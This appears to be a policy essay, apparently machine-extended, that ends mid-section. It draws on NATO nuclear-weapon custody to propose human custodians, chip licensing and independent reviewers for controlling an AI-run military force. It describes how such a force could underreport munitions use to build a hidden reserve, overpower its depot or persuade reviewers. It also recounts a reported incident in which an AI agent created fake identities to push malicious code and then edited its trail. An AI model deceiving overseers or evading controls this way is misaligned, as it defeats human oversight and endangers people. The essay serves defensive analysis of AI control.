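Britain also plans to rejoin the nuclear-sharing mission. In June 2025 it announced it would buy at least 12 F-35As and base them at Marham, which already has 24 vaults from the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda expect the mission to begin in the early 2030s, while Kristensen and colleagues expect it in the middle of the decade. British aircraft would carry American bombs under American custody, even though Britain has its own nuclear weapons on submarines.

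NATO rehearses handling the bombs every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. Antena 3's *NATO începe manevrele nucleare anuale Steadfast Noon în Italia. Participă si România* (2026) reports that forces from 17 countries joined the 2026 exercise in Italy. Military experts say that crews usually practice moving dummy bombs from the vaults to the aircraft and mounting them. This is useful practice for an authorized release, but it does not test how the custodians would refuse to release the weapons or hold out against a hostile host.

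### Talks with possible new hosts

On 18 June 2026 NATO's Nuclear Planning Group issued its first public statement since 2007. The ministers agreed to keep modernizing NATO's nuclear capabilities and to strengthen nuclear planning, but named no new host country.

In June 2023 Poland's prime minister publicly sought a more direct part in nuclear sharing, as Kristensen and colleagues noted that year. On 1 June 2026 the Financial Times reported talks on placing nuclear-capable aircraft in more European countries. An agreement was not imminent, according to a source cited in Höller's *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026) records that Poland and Lithuania then confirmed they were discussing their part in nuclear deterrence with Washington. In July Secretary General Mark Rutte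 did not rule out more American weapons in Europe but would not discuss details, according to inSüdthüringen's *Abschreckung gegen Russland*. This was a change of tone from 2021, when his predecessor said there were no plans to station the weapons in any additional countries.

The talks could lead to different arrangements. The United States could base its own nuclear-capable aircraft in Poland without storing any bombs there. It could store bombs there for American crews, as it does at Aviano. Or it could certify Polish aircraft and crews, which would make Poland a user nation. Only the last would extend dual-key custody, and it is unclear from public reports which one officials have in mind.

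Finland's parliament voted on 17 June to lift the country's ban on nuclear weapons. The government had proposed the change in March to remove legal barriers to defending Finland as part of NATO. President Alexander Stubb has since said there are no plans to put nuclear weapons on Finnish soil in peacetime, but his statement does not rule out a wartime deployment.

Lithuania has a higher legal barrier. Its constitution, as adopted in 1992, prohibits weapons of mass destruction and foreign military bases on its territory, so hosting American bombs would require a constitutional change as well as talks with Washington. NATO also declared in 1997, in its Founding Act with Russia, that it had no intention of building nuclear storage sites in countries that joined later. Several analysts consider that pledge dead since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

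A wartime-only deployment would be hard on the custodians, who would arrive in the middle of a crisis at a base that might have no vaults, no resident munitions squadron and no host guards trained for the job. Marham may need about a decade of work even though it already has vaults. Poland, Lithuania and Finland border Russian territory, and Poland and Lithuania also border Belarus, so a detachment there would have to plan for capture by an invading army as well as for trouble with the host. Planners would probably respond to both risks by keeping the bombs farther back and flying them forward late, which would add delay.

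The American presence in Europe may also change. On the day of the planning group's statement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American bases and forces there. Large cuts could leave the custodians more dependent on their hosts for help in an emergency, even if the number of bombs stayed the same.

France is offering its neighbors an arrangement without dual-key custody. Under the "forward deterrence" plan that President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026, French nuclear-capable fighters could deploy temporarily to allied bases. Ten European countries have joined the plan to varying degrees. Because France would supply both the weapons and the aircraft and keep the decision to itself, no weapons would be set aside for the host's forces, and the host could not block a strike by withholding its crews.

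### Russia and Belarus

Moscow also had nuclear weapons on foreign soil after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, when more than 6,000 were left in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Although all three countries agreed to send them back, the return took five years, and the last weapons left in November 1996, as Kristensen and colleagues recounted in 2023.

Russia's current arrangement with Belarus resembles NATO's. Belarus changed its constitution in February 2022 to remove a ban on nuclear weapons. Russia has since supplied it with Iskander missile launchers and trained its crews to deliver nuclear weapons with them and with Su-25 aircraft. In June 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that the first warheads had arrived. Belarusian forces would operate the launchers and aircraft, and Kristensen and colleagues believe that Russia would control the warheads.

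The expected custodian is the 12th GUMO, the Russian Defense Ministry department that maintains and transports the country's nuclear weapons. Its personnel would have to staff any storage site and live apart from the Belarusian troops. The two governments reportedly signed documents on storage procedures in May 2023, but no equivalent of the American rules on access, withheld components or release is public. Outsiders therefore do not know whether a Belarusian crew would face a coded lock, a Russian guard or both.

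President Alexander Lukashenko has claimed more authority than this arrangement would normally give him. He has said that he can veto the use of the weapons, and also that "these are our weapons and we will use them". Like a NATO ally's veto, his is believable to the extent that Belarusian crews and launchers are needed. It would not bind Russian forces in Belarus, which now have the nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile. The second claim implies that Belarus could use the weapons independently, which Kristensen and colleagues think Russia is extremely unlikely to allow.

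Russia may not have any warheads in Belarus to guard. Satellite images of a depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus, show new layers of fencing, checkpoints, a communications antenna and a rail station under construction, which are consistent with nuclear storage. But Reform.news' *NATO Sees No Nuclear Weapons in Belarus* (2026) reports that a senior NATO official told a Belarusian journalist in June 2026 that the alliance saw no sign of Russian nuclear weapons in the country, though Russia could deploy them fairly quickly. His statement weakens Putin's claim but does not disprove it, because NATO has its own reasons to play down a Russian threat and an empty depot looks much like a full one from above.

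If the official is right, Russia has kept the strongest form of custody available, because Belarus has the launchers and trained crews while the warheads are in another country. Even if the warheads do move to the depot at Asipovichy, they will be about 10 kilometers from the Iskander garages, whereas a bomb at Volkel may be directly beneath the aircraft that would carry it. That distance would slow the weapons' use and require convoys or trains that an enemy could attack. Russia can accept these drawbacks because Belarus adds little to what it can already strike from its own territory.

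## Which assets of an AI-run force a separate custodian could hold

Belarus may have launchers and trained crews for Russian warheads that are still in Russia. An AI-run force could work on similar terms. Its AI systems would take the allied squadron's place as the operating force, and would plan, train, move and keep watch. A separate body would hold something the force needed in order to do great harm, and would hand it over only on a lawful order.

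The arrangement would have to deal with two dangers that NATO's planners did not face, AI systems that pursue a mistaken objective and intruders who take control of those systems through their software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very rapid AI progress, points out that a cyberattack could disable an automated military or give the attacker control of it. If a custodian held the munitions, an attacker who took control would gain a largely unarmed force.

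### Who has proposed something similar

Coup plotters have usually needed soldiers to obey them, and soldiers can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' work. They recommended that governments should buy military AI systems from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of these systems to stage a coup.

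These measures would divide the force among several commanders or suppliers, but each part would keep its weapons. Custody would leave the force under one command and separate it from its weapons. A government might want to do both, because dividing the force does not help if all the parts have the same fault.

Few published works seem to compare the control of AI-run forces with NATO's custody of nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws on the history of nuclear arms control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes an expert discussion of what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. Perhaps the closest comparison is the Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority*, a web page that uses the American President's launch authority, coded locks and the two-person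 rule as a case study in delegation. But those controls operate within one country's chain of command, whereas NATO's dual-key custody divided control between two countries.

### Military AI at the end of 2026

No government has announced a force run mostly by AI, but the United States is preparing for more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas now a human initiates them. It also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine is about the future.

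The Pentagon also wants to put its scattered drone programs under one headquarters. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and with some of the powers of an armed service. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and using them in combat. This may be efficient, but it could give one command control over both the supply of weapons and their use, which custody depends on keeping separate.

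The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The 2023 version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that they agreed easily because neither leader would have considered anything else. The head of US Strategic Command has spoken of using AI to collect, process and share data faster, and other nuclear powers tend to describe it as an aid to human decision-makers, according to War on the Rocks. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance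 at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control".

The American rules are also changing. The June memorandum rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. A 2024 framework issued under that memorandum had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from steps critical to the President's nuclear decisions. The defense authorization act for 2025 still states, as national policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out those decisions. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further and deny funds to fully autonomous nuclear command systems (John Quincy Adams Society, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that the nuclear powers formally commit to human control and discuss automated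 "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps toward nuclear escalation.

All these rules concern who makes the decision or how the command system works. None requires a separate body to hold the weapons in case the rules fail.

### What made warheads suitable

NATO's custodians could do their job partly because of what a nuclear warhead is. Five of its properties help in judging other assets:

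- It is a physical object. A custodian who has a warhead in his vault knows that nobody else has it.
- It is scarce. Even the 7,000 American weapons in Europe in 1971 were few enough to store at guarded sites.
- It is indispensable for a particular kind of harm. An F-100 without its nuclear bomb could still drop ordinary ones, so custody prevented only nuclear attacks.
- It is countable. A custodian has to notice a loss before he can respond. The lapse at Minot showed that even a short inventory needs people to check it.
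- It is slow to replace. Belgium or Turkey could not have made another warhead if the Americans refused to release one. France tested its own in 1960, and after that an American custodian could not have kept it from having nuclear weapons.

The table applies this test to the assets of an AI-run force.

| Asset | What favors custody | What weakens it | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | They have all five properties | The need for speed pushes them onto launchers | High |
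| Large conventional missiles | They are easy to count and slow to build | A long war uses them up, so the custodian has to release many at once | Fairly high |
| Shells and small drone warheads | Most attacks need them | They are numerous, and many factories can make them | Moderate |
| Fuzes | A few guards can hold thousands | A workshop may be able to make crude substitutes | Moderate, and better as a second barrier |
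| Armed drones | They are physical and countable | The force needs them to train, and can put them to harmful use unarmed | Low |
| AI chips | They are scarce, and few factories can make advanced ones | The force needs them running all the time | Low for storage, higher for a remote lock |
| Model weights | A lab can restrict access to them | Anyone with access can copy them | Very low |

Fuzes are the closest conventional equivalent to the arming plug. A fuze sets off a munition's explosive at the right moment, and in many designs it is a separate part. A custodian could keep the fuzes in one building and let the force handle the much bulkier munitions. This works less well for modern missiles whose fuzes are built into the electronics, or for small drone munitions simple enough that the force could improvise a fuze.

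Under NATO's arrangement, the allies kept their own aircraft, so a squadron could train all year without touching a nuclear bomb. If a custodian held an AI-run force's drones, the force would need a release for every routine flight, including those for training and keeping watch. The custodian would soon be approving hundreds of requests a day and would struggle to give any of them much thought. Holding only the warheads would allow routine flights without a release, but it would limit only what the force could do with explosives. An unarmed drone can still follow people, block a runway or crash into a vehicle.

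### Why copyable software fails the test

A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored as files. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Holding the official copy therefore does not prevent the force from running another. The force also needs a working copy to operate, so the custodian cannot keep the weights in a vault until a crisis.

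Encryption helps protect weights in storage. But the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an insider or a skilled attacker may be able to take them then. If the AI systems are the danger, they may also have access to the computers that hold their weights.

Chips are a better candidate because they are physical and hard to make. But they are harder to withhold than warheads, because the force has its chips until someone takes them away, while a warhead can't be used until the custodian releases it. To stop a data center during a crisis, the custodian has to cut its power or seize it, and the force may resist.

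Hardware-based licensing would restore the default. A chip would run only with a valid license, and the process would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds into each chip a circuit that can check digital signatures.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the custodian.
3. The custodian signs a license that contains the number and permits a fixed amount of computing.
4. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the number matches, and runs until the permitted amount is used up.
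5. It then stops or slows down until a new license arrives.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of separate checking circuits spread across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie and several colleagues, would instead place a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check how people were using the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help a custodian count the chips but not stop them from running.

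A license expires unless the custodian keeps renewing it, whereas a PAL stops protecting a weapon once someone enters the code. If each license lasts 30 days, a force that turns against its owner could keep computing for up to 30 days after the last renewal. A one-day license would cut this to one day, but a day of enemy jamming could then shut down the whole force. Lemnitzer raised the same objection to the PAL, and it is stronger here because the force needs the chips all the time.

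Petrie's design is for the next generation of chips, so it would not control those already in use. A force that possesses a chip also has time to attack it physically, and no one has shown that a commercial chip could withstand a wealthy state's attacks for years. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objected in 2025 that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a built-in kill switch. This risk is serious for a military force because an enemy who stole the custodian's signing key could deny the force its computers or license stolen ones.

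Licensing also leaves out the processors aboard drones, which are much less powerful than data-center chips and can be made in many factories. A drone that carries a trained model may be able to finish its mission after the data center has stopped. Licensing would therefore do more to limit the force's planning and training than to stop an attack already in progress.

### A drone force with a human-run depot

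Suppose a country has an AI-run force of 10,000 small attack drones. The force keeps the drones, and people from a separate agency keep 20,000 warheads in a depot. These numbers are invented.

A surprise attack could begin before any warheads left the depot, so the force keeps a small ready stock. Planners expect the force to use 50 warheads an hour in the opening fight, and a delivery takes four hours, so it needs 200 on hand. In quieter periods, the depot replaces up to 100 used warheads a day.

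If the force misbehaves and deliveries stop immediately, it can use at most 200 warheads, however many drones it has. NATO's limit of two alert aircraft per squadron worked the same way. But even one nuclear bomb could have been a catastrophe, so the NATO limit reduced the worst case without making it tolerable. The damage from 200 small explosive charges might be tolerable, depending on where the force used them.

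An AI-run force can use more warheads without authorization if deliveries continue or it can make its own. The most it can use is S + dt + mT, where S is its ready stock, d is the number delivered each day, t is the number of days before deliveries stop, m is the number it can make each day, and T is the number of days until its owner regains control.

| What happens | Calculation | Warheads available |
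|---|---|---|
| Deliveries stop at once | 200 | 200 |
| The custodian takes three days to notice | 200 + 3 × 100 | 500 |
| Deliveries stop, but the force makes 50 a day for 30 days | 200 + 30 × 50 | 1,700 |
| Both of these happen | 200 + 300 + 1,500 | 2,000 |
| The force captures the whole depot | 200 + 20,000 | 20,200 |

Local manufacture weakens the custodian's control more than anything except the loss of the depot, because it adds to the force's supply of warheads every day and the custodian cannot stop it by refusing deliveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a non-state group could build a new automated military from scratch, in which case a custodian would have no role. The scheme therefore needs control over factories, explosives and machine tools as well as finished warheads. Small drone warheads are probably too easy to make for the scheme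 to work against a force with its own industrial base. It is more promising for large guided missiles, which can require specialized parts and take many months to produce.

Deliveries also create a counting problem that NATO's custodians never had, since no ally ever used a nuclear weapon. If the force reports using 100 warheads a day but uses only 90, it can build a secret reserve of 1,000 in 100 days. The custodians would have to inspect the ready stock themselves and find an independent way to check what the force had used.

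A larger force makes the ceiling harder to estimate. Ten such forces with 200 warheads each would have 2,000 in total. In NATO, the chance that ten squadrons would all disobey on the same day was tiny. But ten AI-run units with copies of the same model might all respond to the same flaw or malicious instruction, so planners should add their ready stocks together. Different models from different suppliers would be less likely to fail simultaneously, which is another reason to follow Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's advice.

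Limiting the number of warheads does not necessarily limit the harm they could do, because even a few could kill a cabinet, though two hundred would do little against an army. If the main worry is a coup, the safest course might be to keep no ready stock near the capital and accept that the units there would respond more slowly.

### Could the force overpower its custodian?

An AI-run force with thousands of drones could probably defeat a few dozen guards. NATO's detachments were also outnumbered, but they could count on the ally having political reasons not to attack. Those reasons might not restrain an AI system with a faulty objective, and a commander attempting a coup might already have decided to ignore them.

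Until the force captures the depot, it can attack only with the warheads in its ready stock. In the example, the guards have to withstand 200 warheads rather than 20,000. That is still a dangerous attack, but planners know how large a threat to prepare for, and a smaller ready stock makes the depot easier to defend.

If custodians kept the warheads in one depot and their fuzes in another, the force would have to capture both to get usable weapons, and reach the second before its custodians could react. The two custodial detachments should not share a guard force or a telephone line. Storing the fuzes separately adds a delivery to every release, so it suits the large reserve better than the ready stock.

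A coded lock on each warhead would let the custodians keep the codes far from the depot. The lock might add little to the cost of an expensive missile, but it could cost more than the explosive in a cheap drone warhead, and the force might find it easier to build new warheads than to open locked ones. An AI-run force might also be unusually good at finding flaws in a digital lock, especially if the AI systems running the force had helped design it, so a simple mechanical lock could be safer.

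Custodians could also destroy what they were guarding. Destroying a room full of fuzes would be easier than disabling a Jupiter warhead in a hurry, and doing so by mistake would waste money and reduce readiness but would not spread nuclear material. But an enemy could fake an attack by the force to trick the custodians into disarming their own side. Destroying only the fuzes would limit the damage if a second reserve existed elsewhere.

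A more distant depot gives the custodians more warning, but it requires a larger ready stock. If the depot were 12 hours away, the force would need 600 warheads on hand for the opening fight, and the worst unauthorized use would triple. The best place for a depot is far enough away for the guards to see an attack coming, but no farther. That range may be narrow, since drones can fly much faster than trucks can drive.

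The force could also weaken its custodians without attacking them. A depot that depended on the AI-run force for patrols, trucks or communications would be as exposed as the Americans were at Incirlik. The custodians need their own patrols, trucks and communications, and their software should not come from the model that runs the force.

### Independence from the government

NATO's custodians answered to the American President and were never meant to overrule him. If a government copied that arrangement for an AI-run force at home, the custodians would protect against a fault in the AI systems, an intruder or a disobedient commander, but not against the country's leader, whose orders they would authenticate and obey.

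This matters more for an AI-run force because replacing soldiers with AI may also remove an older check on the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could gradually lose influence to AI, describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. Soldiers can refuse some orders, and they may overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automation weakens both restraints. With custodians, some people would still have to take part, and a few of them might refuse to arm an attack on their own citizens. But there would be far fewer custodians than the soldiers the AI replaced, and a leader could choose them for their loyalty.

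One alternative is to build weapons that can refuse orders themselves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* explains that such weapons would undermine governments' promise that humans will control their autonomous weapons. The same weaknesses that might lead a weapon to carry out a lawful order badly could also lead it to reject one wrongly. A separate custodian has the advantage that people decide to refuse, and others can question them about it afterwards.

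A supplier could also act as a check, but American policy now works against this. Firstpost reports that the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to remove contract terms against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The White House memorandum then told agencies to ensure that no company could, without the federal government's knowledge and approval, disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on. The rule has a good rationale, since voters did not elect the company and a supplier's refusal in the middle of a war could lead to deaths. But a commercial custodian that needs the government's approval to act would be useless as a check on the government.

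That leaves other public bodies as possible custodians. A legislature could give the munitions to an agency whose head the executive could not easily dismiss, or require officials from two branches of government to approve a release from the reserve. The AEC was a weaker version of this, because the President could order it to hand over the weapons and eventually did. A stronger custodian would need a law that the executive could not suspend in an emergency, its own budget, and guards who did not answer to the armed forces. General Nichols's complaint about serving "two masters" would fully apply to this arrangement. The country might lose battles if the custodian refused a lawful request during an invasion.

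A custodian can also be outside the user's government, as the Americans were in NATO. A small country could accept a foreign veto over its AI-run force, particularly if it already bought its missiles from the ally that would hold them. The United States and China would almost certainly refuse one, but they might let rivals verify that people were guarding the munitions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that each country could have an interest in its adversaries keeping human control. Inspectors can count missiles in a depot much more easily than they can check what a model will do.

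For a major power, the most realistic compromise would probably treat forces at home and abroad differently. Units facing a foreign enemy could have large ready stocks under the ordinary chain of command, because delay there is dangerous. Units near the country's own cities could have very small ready stocks, with the reserve held by a body the executive does not control. A leader could try to fly armed units home from the front, but moving them would take time and others would probably notice.

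## How release could be authorized when the force supplies the information

A custodian who holds an AI-run force's warheads can make sure that none leave the depot without a genuine order. But whoever decides whether to give that order may have to rely mostly on the force requesting the warheads for warnings of attack, target data and damage reports. If those reports are wrong, a minister could lawfully order a needless attack, and the custodian would open the depot because the code was correct.

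NATO had a milder version of this problem. In a 1968 exercise, for example, staff officers made the battle look desperate to win approval for nuclear use. But in a real war, thousands of pilots, company commanders and liaison officers would have seen the fighting, and some would have contradicted a false report. Replacing soldiers with AI systems removes most of these witnesses.

The reports could be wrong by accident, because a sensor has failed or the AI systems have misread its data. An intruder could also alter the reports. The AI systems might produce misleading reports, for example if their training rewarded winning battles and nobody checked how they obtained their munitions. False reports can also keep deliveries going. If the force leaves dead civilians out of its damage reports, the authorizer may not know to stop supplying it.

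### Two reviewers and one picture

An obvious remedy is to require two people to approve each release. Suppose each reviewer approves 5% of the requests he would refuse if he knew the facts. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both approve 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of those requests.

Now suppose that in half the cases both reviewers rely on the same false picture and so reach the same answer. In those cases, 5% of the bad requests pass, as they would with one reviewer. In the other half, the reviewers err independently and 0.25% pass. The overall rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.25%, or about 2.6%. That is about ten times the rate for two independent reviewers and about half the rate for one.

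| Share of cases in which reviewers rely on the same picture | Bad requests that pass two reviewers | Bad requests that pass three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| One in ten | 0.73% | 0.51% |
| Half | 2.63% | 2.51% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If the reviewers see the same information half the time, a third reviewer hardly helps, and no number of reviewers can bring the error rate below 2.5%. Giving two reviewers separate information in most cases works much better than adding more reviewers.

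Adding reviewers also blocks more good requests. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, and half the time they all see the same information and make the same decision, while otherwise they decide independently. Two reviewers would then block 7.4% of good requests, and three would block 9.6%. The third reviewer therefore makes the force noticeably less ready while adding almost no protection.

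The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that a shared false picture misleads reviewers no more often than any other bad request. A convincing picture could mislead them much more often. If it led both reviewers to approve 40% of the requests for which they relied on it, about 20% of all bad requests would pass.

### Separate sensors, inspectors and communications

The reviewers' agency would not have to duplicate the force's whole sensor network, because a release usually depends on a few claims, such as that enemy aircraft have crossed a certain line or that a unit is down to its last 50 warheads. The agency could check the first claim with a few radars and cameras of its own, or with data from an ally. The data should reach the reviewers without passing through the force's software, because a program that filters out apparent errors could also remove evidence that contradicts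 the force's claims. It would also be safer for the agency to use different kinds of sensor from the force's, because enemy decoys that fooled one set would then be less likely to fool the other.

Inspectors are better suited to checking stocks than warnings of attack. In the earlier example, a drone force hid ten warheads a day by overstating how many it had used. Suppose inspectors arrive at random on one day in ten and always detect a false count. The chance that they miss the fraud for 20 days, by which time the force has hidden 200 warheads, is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. After 100 days it is about one in 38,000. But random visits offer little protection against a single false warning of attack, because nine times out of ten no inspector would be there to check it.

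The reviewers' communications need the same separation from the force. If the force carries their messages, a fault or an intruder could delay the one dissent. The reviewers should also record their decisions before they talk to each other, since a reviewer who has accepted false information may pass it on to a colleague.

These checks take time and money, and they will sometimes contradict the force when it is right. The authorizer then has to decide which source to believe, possibly within minutes. Deciding in advance which claims need independent confirmation would help. A request to replace used warheads during a long war might need only a count, while a request to arm units near the capital might need confirmation from people there.

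### Evidence on persuasion

The force's AI systems might also argue for a release, and there is good evidence that AI can argue persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for several minutes with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

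Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

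The advantage seems to have come from how much information AI could produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, and whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

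Unlike trained custodians, these participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters of opinion, with little at stake and no duty to verify anything. A custodian who only has to match a code has little to be persuaded about, but the authorizer and the reviewers are more exposed because they have to judge whether a release is necessary. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that offers little protection when a decision takes minutes.

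An easy precaution would be to require the force to submit its requests on a short fixed form listing the threat, place, quantity and evidence. Reviewers could ask for more data, but the force's AI systems could not hold an open-ended conversation with them. The experiment suggests that this would reduce the systems' advantage, though the slowed-down AI still changed people's minds about as well as a coached champion. A short form also leaves out details that might have exposed a mistake, so reviewers need access to the underlying evidence.

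### Evidence on deception

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported deception outside a laboratory conversation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges with seven models. In ten runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

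In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

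The maintainer was a little like a reviewer because he controlled access to something the agent wanted, and the agent tried to fake support for its request. A second review adds no protection if the requester invented the second reviewer. Reviewers in a release system should therefore know each other in person and use credentials that the force cannot issue. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the incident also led cybersecurity specialists to warn against approvals that rest on one person's judgment.

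iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent also mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research. A military system that made the same kind of error could request an attack on the wrong people without any intent to deceive, and a search for signs of deceit would not find the error.

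The test conditions made such behavior more likely. The researchers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible without exceeding its intended scope. AISI is unsure how far the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, so ten runs in 122 is a poor guide to how often a military system would behave this way. A trained custodian would also have rules, colleagues and a secure channel that a software maintainer may lack.

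The activity went on from 25 to 28 July before AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, but they had been unaware of the activity for up to three days. A similar delay would matter to a custodian, because in the drone example three days gave the force 300 extra warheads.

### Fighting faster than people can decide

Independent checks are of little use if the fight is over before they finish. If enemy drones appear 30 kilometers away and fly at 150 kilometers an hour, they arrive in 12 minutes. A 20-minute review would finish too late to authorize the defense, so the defending units must already have their munitions. NATO's alert aircraft carried bombs because of a similar pressure to be ready.

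Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described an "always/never dilemma" to the Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). He said a country must always be able to use its nuclear weapons when its leaders order it, even after a devastating attack, but must never suffer an accidental or unauthorized use. Measures that help with one requirement often harm the other. A weapon that stays locked when something goes wrong "fails safe", but if its owner needed it then, it has also "failed impotent", in Feaver's phrase.

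Leaders have often dealt with the problem by giving authority in advance. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* says that up to seven senior American commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. It also says that during the Cuban missile crisis Norstad, then SACEUR, received advance authority to use nuclear weapons if Russia attacked Western Europe. This account is more specific than the declassified evidence on NATO procedure, but it does not show whether his authority covered weapons held for allied forces.

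Advance authority is legal, cheap and hard for an enemy to disrupt. But the commander must hold everything needed to give a valid order, so he can also make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers add that authority is difficult to take back during a fast-moving crisis. They consider advance authority easier to justify for defensive weapons, which are useful only briefly and do less to escalate a war if misused. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that letting lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely.

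For an AI-run force, advance authority would mean leaving the codes or the armed munitions with the AI systems. The ready stock of 200 warheads in the drone example is a small release of this kind. The practical problem is making such releases large enough for the fighting but small enough that a mistake would be survivable.

### Terms for a limited release

A release order could limit how many munitions the force gets, where it may use them and for how long. It could also require the force to return unused munitions and specify what the custodian should do if he loses contact with the authorizer. Each of these terms reduces readiness somewhat.

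| Term | What it protects against | What it costs in readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One bad decision arming the whole force | Units may run out in a larger battle than planners expected |
| Place | Use of the munitions at home or far from the front | Units cannot quickly help a neighboring sector |
| Expiry | An old order remaining valid after the crisis has passed | Munitions may become useless in the middle of a fight |
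| Return of unused stock | A slow build-up of munitions outside custody | Units are less prepared for a second attack |
| Refusal when communications fail | Release on a forged message or a guess | An enemy who cuts the line stops resupply |

Quantity is the easiest limit to enforce, because the custodian controls how many warheads go onto the truck. In the drone example, planners expected the force to use 50 warheads an hour, so a release for a full day's fighting would be 1,200. If the custodians sent six batches of 200 instead, the force could misuse far fewer before anyone stopped the next delivery. But the authorizer would have to confirm the supply six times a day, and one lost message could leave a unit without warheads.

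Once the munitions have left the depot, limits on place and time depend on the force's compliance unless something in the munitions enforces them. A lock could disable the munitions after 12 hours or outside a certain area. It would need a trustworthy clock and, to limit place, a position signal, which an enemy might jam or fake. Where such a lock is too expensive, a custodian could enforce a rougher limit by delivering only to units at the front and choosing munitions without the range to reach the capital.

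An authorization that expires works best if the unit can renew it before the deadline. With a 12-hour limit and renewal every four hours, a unit that loses contact can fight for eight to 12 more hours, depending on how recently it renewed. As with chip licenses, a shorter limit would make jamming more effective.

Making the force return unused warheads would be hard, because it could again overstate how many it had used. The custodians can withhold the next delivery until the numbers agree, but during a battle that would punish a unit whose records are wrong because the enemy destroyed its store. Inspectors would have to accept some unexplained losses and set a limit on them.

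### What to do when the line goes dead

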